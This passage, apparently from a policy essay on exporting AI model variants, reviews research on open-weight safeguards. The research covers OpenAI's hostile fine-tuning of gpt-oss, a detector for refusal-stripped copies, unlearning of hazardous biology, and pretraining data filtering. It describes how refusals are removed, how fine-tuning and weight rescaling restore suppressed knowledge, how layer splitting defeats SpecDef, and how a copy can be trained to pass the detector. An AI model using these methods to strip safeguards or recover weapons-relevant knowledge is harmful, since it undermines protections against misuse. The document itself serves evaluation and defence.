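Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α adjusts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the earlier calculation for a classifier that stops 99 attempts in 100. If α is lower, each retry helps less, because a model that has failed once tends to fail in the same way again. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

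### Why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a level called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that lets them create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. The strengthened gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was also below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

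OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model came close to the strengthened gpt-oss. The company gave this argument more weight than in earlier releases because it has little control over an open model once the weights are public.

OpenAI's arguments on biology and cybersecurity would have been just as strong if gpt-oss had shipped without refusals, because both rest on how limited the model is after an attacker has modified it. This counts against making an export variant by training a fully capable model to refuse and then delivering the weights.

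OpenAI made a budget claim that covers fine-tuning, as any budget claim about delivered weights must. The strength of the evidence for it depends on the attacker, the comparison models and who ran the test.

### Was the attacker strong enough?

The attacker was unusually strong in some ways. Few outsiders have training software as good as OpenAI's, and the team thought assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice has.

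But they also list ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The cyber result may be especially likely to become outdated, because better software around the model can sometimes fix problems such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. An attacker in December 2026 can use better tools with the same weights that were published in August 2025.

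The budget also has a limit. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. OpenAI had excluded this case from its test. The case matters for open weights because ordinary users don't have to do the difficult work if a professional team does it once and shares the result, as Tse and colleagues point out. A regulator should therefore base the budget for a public release on the strongest group likely to share its work. For a private sale, the strongest likely buyer is a better guide, with some allowance for leaks.

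### How much rested on the comparisons

The judgement that o3 was below High was itself close. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. The judgement therefore depended heavily on whether finding mistakes in laboratory protocols is what holds a novice back. One outside reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal that no other test did. The new TroubleshootingBench supports OpenAI's view, since o3 also scored below the experts there. Still, a strengthened gpt-oss that triples the expert baseline on questions about creating biological threats is not obviously harmless, and I would trust the scores more than the "below High" classification.

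OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with another open model, DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI says they were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer added much. That argument would have been weaker a few weeks earlier. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI strengthened gpt-oss but not the other models, which also had no browser in the main tests. Their worst-case capabilities were therefore probably higher than their scores.

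Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying too much on this kind of comparison. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can reach a High level without any single release looking like a big step.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what the scores meant. But it invited comments from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. For example, OpenAI added the protocol-debugging data after METR asked for training material closer to ProtocolQA, and it separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability.

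METR's review was narrow, though, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, which METR says did not change its conclusions.

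The biggest gap is the lack of a published threshold for the High danger level. METR asked for clear criteria for High and a justification for them. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or say how it had registered them. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but can't tell what score would have stopped the release. For an export certificate, a regulator would need that cutoff before the test began.

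### Has anyone repeated the test?

When OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy, it decided that the August findings still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for the models' abilities, since an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway. Reusing earlier findings would be bad practice for export variants, where a small change in training may be exactly what the seller is asking a regulator to approve. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the later training or the tools.

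They also call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open release. Z.AI's support for this position is notable because it released its own GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through wider hosted access, and only then as a full download. A staged release gives people time to find problems, but it doesn't show what the weights can do after an attacker has retrained them.

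As of December 2026, no developer or government body appears to have published a comparable study of a 2026 model. The closest government work may be a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. They tested the version Moonshot was hosting, a few days before the company published the weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so it had fewer refusals to remove. That does not settle how much more capable fine-tuning could make it.

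The same test would also be harder to pass now. In 2025 OpenAI could say that even its best released models were well below High in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and safe releases would then need new methods.

### Checking whether a copy still has its refusals

A seller or hosting platform may also want to know whether someone has removed the refusals from a particular copy. Such copies, often advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", appear within days of major open releases. If nobody is supposed to change the weights, the seller or platform can easily check by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's. Checking is difficult when customers are allowed to fine-tune their copies, because legitimate copies then differ from the original too.

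Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, offers a check for that case. The checker needs the suspect copy and a trusted original, and takes two measurements:

- The activation gap, ρ, compares how differently each model's internal numbers respond to harmful and harmless requests. It is the suspect's difference divided by the original's, so it is near 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear.
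- The weight energy, E₁, looks at how the suspect's weights differ from the original's, and measures how much of the change follows a single simple pattern. Edits that strip refusals tend to score high, but so do some harmless edits.

The check puts both measures on a common scale and adds them: s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁), where z is how far a value lies from the average of a reference group. A high score suggests that someone has removed the refusals.

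Hurtado tried this on 57 stripped copies and 37 harmlessly modified ones, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. A randomly chosen stripped copy scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. When Hurtado tuned the cut-off on the same models, the check caught 53 of the 57 stripped copies (93%) and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. When he set the cut-off without using the family under test, the check caught 90% and wrongly flagged 11%.

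That is good enough for deciding which copies to look at more closely, but not for punishing anyone. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 modified copies, of which 50 have lost their refusals. At those rates it would catch 45 of them and flag about 105 others, so most of the copies it flagged would be harmless. The false-alarm rate could be higher in practice, because none of the harmless copies tested had extra safety training, which can change the weights in a similar way.

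The check works only if the reference model is the genuine original. When Hurtado compared two stripped copies with a reference that had also lost its refusals, both copies passed. The seller therefore has to supply a signed original, and the checker can't accept one from the person under suspicion. An owner who knows the check can also train a copy to pass it. Hurtado trained one small Qwen model this way, and it passed while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test requests and keeping most of its general ability.

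A more basic problem for an export regulator would be that a foreign buyer who removes the refusals in private has no reason to hand over the modified copy and can show an inspector an untouched one.

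## Unlearning hazardous biology, and how fast it comes back

A seller who wants to deliver weights could try to erase the dangerous knowledge rather than train the model to refuse. Few sellers can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. If it worked, neither jailbreaks nor fine-tuning could recover the knowledge. Most experiments have used biology, and in most of them the knowledge returned after brief training.

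### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The paper originally counted 4,157 questions, but the public set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

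Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. Some cover research that makes known pathogens spread more easily, which is a step towards designing new ones. Outside lawyers helped check the publication against US export controls. The team also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and later used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

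Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model but much less reliable for one trained specifically to score low.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues first called their method CUT, but most researchers now call it RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It works on the model's activations. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two sets of text, a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set contains research papers on the hazardous topics, and the retain set contains ordinary Wikipedia text.

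Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. RMU's loss has two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here h(t) and h₀(t) are the activations for word t at one chosen layer, h(t) in the copy being trained and h₀(t) in the frozen copy. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the weight of the retain part.

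The forget part of the loss is smallest when every word of a virology paper produces the same meaningless activations, c·u. The later layers then receive noise instead of the information needed to compute an answer. The retain part penalises any change in the model's activations on ordinary text, to confine the damage to hazardous topics.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the forget part in this form. The original version instead chose its direction by comparing the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic with those for "You are an expert at" the same topic, and pushed from expert towards novice.

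Gradient difference is a simpler method. It uses the model's ordinary prediction error as the loss, with the sign reversed for the forget set:

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

The model is trained to get worse at predicting the dangerous text while it continues training on the harmless text. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the term that rewards error on the dangerous text can keep growing until it ruins the whole model. RMU instead moves the model's activations toward a fixed target, and the updates shrink as the activations approach it.

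Li and colleagues tried RMU on two open-weight models:

| Model (scores in %) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after RMU | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The models' scores on hazardous topics fell almost to the level of guessing, while their average score on general knowledge fell only slightly. But they lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the hazardous material, and a foreign hospital would probably notice that loss.

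The team also ran an automated search for a jailbreak on Yi-34B, using only one question from each of the two fields. The original model answered in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The team had hosted models in mind, and suggested serving the unlearned model to everyday users and the full one to approved researchers. Anthropic later separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way, but with filters instead of a change to the weights.

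RMU's design already gave reason for doubt, because the method adjusts the weights of only three layers and leaves nearly all of the original network unchanged.

### Recovering what the model was never retaught

Within months of RMU's release, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples brought back much of the knowledge this unlearning method had apparently removed. Those examples contained no hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model's weights.

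A real attacker would use related material, which works better but makes the result harder to interpret. If a model reads virology papers and then answers virology questions, it may have recovered old knowledge or simply learned from the papers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two:

1. Collect facts that give no help in guessing one another. Knowing when one treaty was signed, for instance, doesn't tell you whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949.
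2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into a training group, T, and a test group, V. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
5. Test it on V. It has not seen those facts since the unlearning and can't infer them from T, so a correct answer beyond what guessing would give must come from the weights.
6. Fine-tune the original model on T in the same way and compare:

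recovery rate = unlearned model's score on V ÷ original model's score on V

The experiments covered RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mostly on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. The facts came from dates of historical events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had lowered the model's general performance by no more than 5%.

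The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, guessing alone would count as a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which restores four-fifths of what unlearning had removed. That is still far too much recovery to support a claim that the capability is gone.

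Deeb and Roger also checked whether training on T accidentally teaches the facts in V, using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. They then taught a model the birth years by fine-tuning and had it unlearn them. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for wrong answers, though still high for RMU. A seller can therefore make unlearning look good by demonstrating it on recently fine-tuned facts, so a checker should insist on tests that use knowledge from the original training.

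The design has two limits that matter for export. First, it needs independent facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into them. Deeb and Roger dropped WMDP's skill-based questions for this reason. The test therefore gives little evidence about exploit-writing, and perhaps little about troubleshooting a failed experiment, which OpenAI treated as the main obstacle for a novice. Second, a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V even though V was still there.

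### Why the knowledge returns so quickly

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. They recorded a Llama model's activations on the forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Those directions seem to carry what the texts have in common, such as their topic, while the many minor ones carry details of individual passages.

Unlearning mostly shifted the dominant directions, and relearning mostly shifted them back. Their analysis predicts the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k:

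share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps (not the group of facts called T above) and c is a constant. A direction with a hundred times the variance recovers in a hundredth of the steps. Almost any text on the right topic will therefore undo most of the unlearning. The derivation assumes that the network is roughly linear around its starting weights and that the attacker's data resemble the forgotten data. The measurements fit the formula reasonably well, and dominant directions often recover by more than 90%.

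The team then built a method that ignores the dominant directions when it computes the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. Combined with two earlier techniques, it did far better than RMU on the held-out-facts test. These are the biology results for Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on the hazardous questions and 65.1% on general knowledge:

| Method (scores in %) | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
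|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Minor directions, with both earlier techniques | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With the same combination, the cybersecurity score rose from 25.9% to 31.6% after relearning, compared with 57.6% for the original model. These are the best results of this kind among the methods discussed here, and a score of 26.4% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

It is less clear that they show removal. The method is designed to move its changes into directions that differ from passage to passage, and Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge hidden fact by fact. The method may have removed the facts, or it may have hidden them in the way this test is worst at detecting. One way to find out would be to teach the model some of the V facts directly and see whether it learns them faster than a model that was never taught them.

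### Methods that slow relearning

Other researchers accept that an attacker will retrain the model, and try to slow the retraining down. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, 2026) shape the model so that the first steps of harmful training achieve very little. They tested this on Zephyr-7B with an unlearning method called NPO, which trains the model to be less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget. After an attacker fine-tuned the model on 60 samples of that text, it answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly with NPO alone and 36% with the added protection.

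Training on sixty samples is a very small attack. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, using harmful instructions instead of biology, the team let the attacker train for longer. After five passes through the data, 1% of the protected model's answers were harmful. After 100 passes, 52.5% were harmful, about the same as for two older defences. Nguyen and colleagues say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

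Attackers can also change the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences across a range of learning rates. Nine of them alter a finished model, and the tenth filters the training data. The team counted the steps each model needed to exceed 60% on WMDP's biology questions. None of the ten held out across the whole range. A selection of the results for Llama-3.1-8B shows why the range matters:

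| Defence | Starting score | Steps at rate 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | not reached in 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

TAR is designed to survive fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate it seemed to work very well, with the model still scoring only 30.7% after 510 steps. A tester who tried only that rate might have certified the model. At the highest rate, the protection lasted 66 steps, which would probably take well under an hour on one rented chip.

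This experiment can't show whether the attacker recovered removed knowledge or taught the model something new, because the target score is higher than the untouched model's starting score. It is better evidence about a budget claim, because it measures how many steps RMU adds to the attacker's work. At the highest rate, RMU added 13 steps.

### Is there a limit to how much a defence can slow an attacker?

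Rosati and colleagues then asked whether a better defence of this kind could work. Their argument starts from curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Where it bends sharply, a long step overshoots and the model breaks down, so the attacker has to take short steps and needs more of them. With ordinary gradient descent, the basic training procedure, the standard guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the curvature:

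k ≥ (L × d)² / ε²

Here k is the number of steps, L is the maximum curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, and ε is how nearly flat the loss has to be before training counts as finished. A defender can't do much about d, because a trained model already lies close to most things that someone might fine-tune it for. The defender could look for a dead end that training can't leave, but these are rare and hard to find, so the remaining option is to change L.

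A defender can raise L without changing what the model does. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and its output is b × a × x. If training raises b by 0.01, the output changes by 1%. If the defender first changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, the output stays the same. But raising b by 0.01 now makes the output eleven times as large, so training at the old learning rate wrecks the model.

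Their method, SpecDef, does this to a few layers of a real network. It amplifies some signals in a layer and inserts another layer that cancels the amplification. With a factor of 10,000, an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B broke down at every learning rate they tried, usually within about ten training steps. The same factor worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Scores on general tests barely changed, even with much larger factors.

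An attacker who knows about the trick can multiply the paired layers back together, as Rosati and colleagues point out. They also prove more generally that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, assuming that the inputs have a limited size and that the parts of the network between the matrices can't amplify signals, or the rates at which they change, without limit. The attacker can then split each matrix into several that each amplify less. If the strongest amplification in any of n layers is M, then adding at most (k − 1) × n layers brings it down to M^(1/k), where k is now the number of pieces per layer. With k = 3, an amplification of a million becomes three steps of a hundred.

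The attack worked in practice on a Llama model with one layer amplified a million times, where adding two layers brought the biology score back to 60% in 100 steps. Protecting every layer forces the attacker to enlarge the model more. For a small model with 360 million weights, undoing amplifications of 100,000, one million and ten million required making the protected model about four, six and ten times larger. That is expensive for a hobbyist with a large model, but Rosati and colleagues don't expect it to stop a state that is developing weapons.

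The proof covers defences that work by slowing training down. It doesn't rule out unlearning that actually removes knowledge, because an attacker would then have to supply that knowledge again, however fast the model trains. It also doesn't cover attackers who can afford to train their own model or distil this one.

### Applying the unlearning again

A seller who hosts the model can also use K-FADE, a method introduced in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026). K-FADE estimates how each change to the weights would affect ordinary answers and picks the changes that affect them least. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did, but changed unrelated answers less.

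K-FADE was no better at withstanding a determined attack. After 200 training steps with eight examples each, nearly all of the biology performance had returned. Training on Wikipedia text alone restored the original score for RMU and another earlier method. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia text, but not against papers on related biology. Even an honest customer that fine-tunes a variant on its own manuals might therefore restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

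The seller can respond by saving the change that unlearning made and adding it again after the customer's training:

new weights = customer's weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

McKinney and colleagues found that adding the saved change from unlearning back to a tuned model lowered its biology score again, even if the model had trained directly on the forget set. K-FADE's saved change worked better than those of the older methods. This repair takes almost no compute because it is only addition, but it restores only part of the unlearning effect. The seller would still have to test each tuned copy for hazardous knowledge and check that it can still do the customer's task.

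Reapplying the change suits hosted access with customer fine-tuning. A buyer who holds the weights has no reason to do it.

### Which claim can unlearning support?

For a hosted variant without customer fine-tuning, unlearning supports something close to the refusal claim. The model may produce nonsense instead of declining, but it doesn't give the dangerous answer when asked. Unlearning could also support a budget claim limited to prompting, if skilled people carry out the attacks. Automated searches are a poor substitute. Deeb and Roger note that other researchers jailbroke RMU models by hand, even though the models had resisted many automated attacks.

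For delivered weights, most of these methods support no budget claim that a regulator should accept. A few dozen training steps can be enough to restore the capability, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. The removal claim has even less support. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of methods and concluded that none makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forgotten material. They consider such equivalence the minimum standard for hazardous knowledge. That standard seems stricter than necessary for a hosted service, where the seller can prevent the buyer from training the model further, but about right for weights that a foreign buyer will keep.

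The method of Xiao and colleagues has the best chance of changing this assessment. Someone other than its developers would need to repeat the held-out-facts test with a wide range of learning rates and with attacks built by people who know how the method works. The tests would also need to include open-ended laboratory problems as well as multiple-choice questions. Most of these experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and a seller would need evidence from a model much closer in size to the one being sold.

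Even then, supporting the claim that the knowledge was removed would require comparing the model with one that was never taught it. A well-funded laboratory can afford to train such a model with seven billion weights.

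## Leaving dangerous material out of training: the Deep Ignorance experiment

The unlearning experiments lacked a comparison model that had never been trained on the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) supplied one. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They trained one model on unfiltered text, and before training the others they removed documents on dual-use biology, which can serve either medicine or weapons.

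If the filter works, the filtered model is itself a never-taught model, so the removal claim is true almost by construction. That leaves the budget claim, which is about how much it would cost a buyer to teach the model what the developer left out.

### How the filter worked

The text came in two batches. The first held 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web pages, and the second held 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and exam-style questions. Running a language model over all of it would have taken a lot of compute, so the team started with a step that needed little.

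1. Build a keyword list. The team gave Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, 15,231 papers from the biology forget set of WMDP, the proxy test used in the unlearning experiments. Llama extracted technical terms, then checked that each was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team also dropped terms that were common in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, ranging from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".
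2. Search every document for those terms. A document with fewer than two goes straight into training, as about 92% of the web pages did.
3. Send the rest to a classifier. This was ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. They set its threshold very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred to remove too much.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword search catches. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first batch and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter does the same to the first batch but uses the classifier on the second, where it removed 4.96%.

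Even running all three steps on all the text would have added only 0.83% to the computing used for training. The larger expense for a seller is the extra training run. Each of these small models took about 15,600 hours of H100 chip time to train, and a $476,000 contract covered the project's training runs.

On a test set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier also mistakenly removed an article on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia page about a cancelled basketball tournament. A seller can tolerate losing documents like these, but the 2% of hazardous documents that the keyword list missed are more worrying.

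### Questions that a model can guess

Multiple-choice tests can make an ignorant model look knowledgeable. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the four options without the question, and each chose correctly at least half the time. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, leaving 868.

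The team also built a version of the test in a format called cloze, which hides the options so that the model can't compare them. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Cloze doesn't suit questions with answers such as "all of the above", so the team left out 197 of the original 1,273 questions.

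| Model (scores in %) | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze version, though a checker who looked only at the first column would conclude that they still knew a good deal. They scored about 34% on the remaining multiple-choice questions, which could reflect leftover knowledge or shortcuts that the screening missed. Filtering hardly reduced general ability, measured as the average score on four standard tests.

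To check whether the filtered models scored lower simply because they had less practice with exam questions, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap between them remained.

The unfiltered model had only modest biology knowledge, though, which limited how much difference filtering could make. The team stopped training the model once it passed 50% on WMDP biology, where Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%.

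### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

The attack used the best material available, the 24,453 papers of the WMDP forget set. The team trained each model on these papers twice, for 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces the activations it used to. One version also trained the model to resist attacks on those activations.

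The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the circuit-breaking models. The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper. The unlearning experiments showed that harmless text can restore suppressed knowledge, but the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to restore.

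The University of Oxford's announcement claimed more than the experiment showed, quoting Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper acknowledges that the attack's 10,000 training steps are not very many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs around $50. That is a tiny fraction of the attack budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss test.

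The only serious obstacle, if there is one, would therefore be collecting the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. But the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and a government with its own virologists could presumably compile a better set.

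### Later experiments found faster recovery

Several groups tested filtering again in 2026, mostly on smaller models and with other topics. They agree that filtering works before anyone attacks the model, but their estimates of how long it holds up under attack vary enormously.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model did, and about a 7,000th to match the phrase-filtered one. When they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the phrase-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with the unlearning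 method RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Deep Ignorance also filtered whole documents, so its large lead over other defences may not be typical.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an even lower figure. Its filtered model with a billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance attack. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but to answer a question about a virus it needs the particular fact.

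Glarou and Jaggi then tried a stronger method than filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Recovery took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But this method uses dangerous documents in training, so the seller can no longer tell a checker that they were left out.

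Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. This reduced performance mainly on viral tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, which had three billion weights. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for larger models.

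The most direct challenge used the Deep Ignorance models themselves. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed the weights without changing what the models do. In models of this type, part of the network compares words by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries q and keys k. If someone multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α, the result is the same:

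(α × q) · (k ÷ α) = q · k

The model gives the same answers as before, but each training step now moves it differently, as with the paired weights in SpecDef, the defence described in the previous section. The team then trained the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, three times each:

| Model (average scores in %) | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
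| Strong filter | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rescaling takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no data. It let the filtered model catch up on the questions used in training, and it made the unfiltered model look as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien's team measured was an artefact of how the weights were scaled.

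That seems too strong. On held-out questions the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, and three runs are too few to show whether that gap is real. The attack also ran for far fewer than 10,000 steps and used plain gradient descent, and other training methods may respond differently to rescaling.

Their theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. If a developer removes a set of documents D before training, and nothing else in the training depends on them, the weights Θ carry no information about D, written I(D; Θ) = 0, which is the best any filter can do. But the equation holds for both the slow-learning and fast-learning versions of a model, so it can't guarantee a minimum number of training steps. It also doesn't cover related knowledge that the model learned from permitted text. A seller can therefore prove that the dangerous documents were left out of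 training and still have no evidence for a budget claim.

### A buyer who already has the papers

Filtering limits what a model can recall much more than what it can do with a document in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the relevant abstract and once with it in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool that fetched the right paper would presumably have the same effect.

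Models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt, and a filtered model with circuit breaking had the strengths of both defences. But no defence the team tested held up when they both fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers and gave them the abstracts.

The open-book test gives limited evidence of what a filtered model could do for a foreign buyer who has a folder of virology papers but no virologist. The team asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so a good score shows that the model can understand a text it is given, but not that it can choose the right paper out of thousands, notice a step missing from a methods section, or work out why an experiment failed. People who know a field search it better than people who don't, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI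 Model Risk Management* (2026) reports no direct test of this in large models. Such a test is probably the most useful experiment that a regulator could commission on filtered variants.

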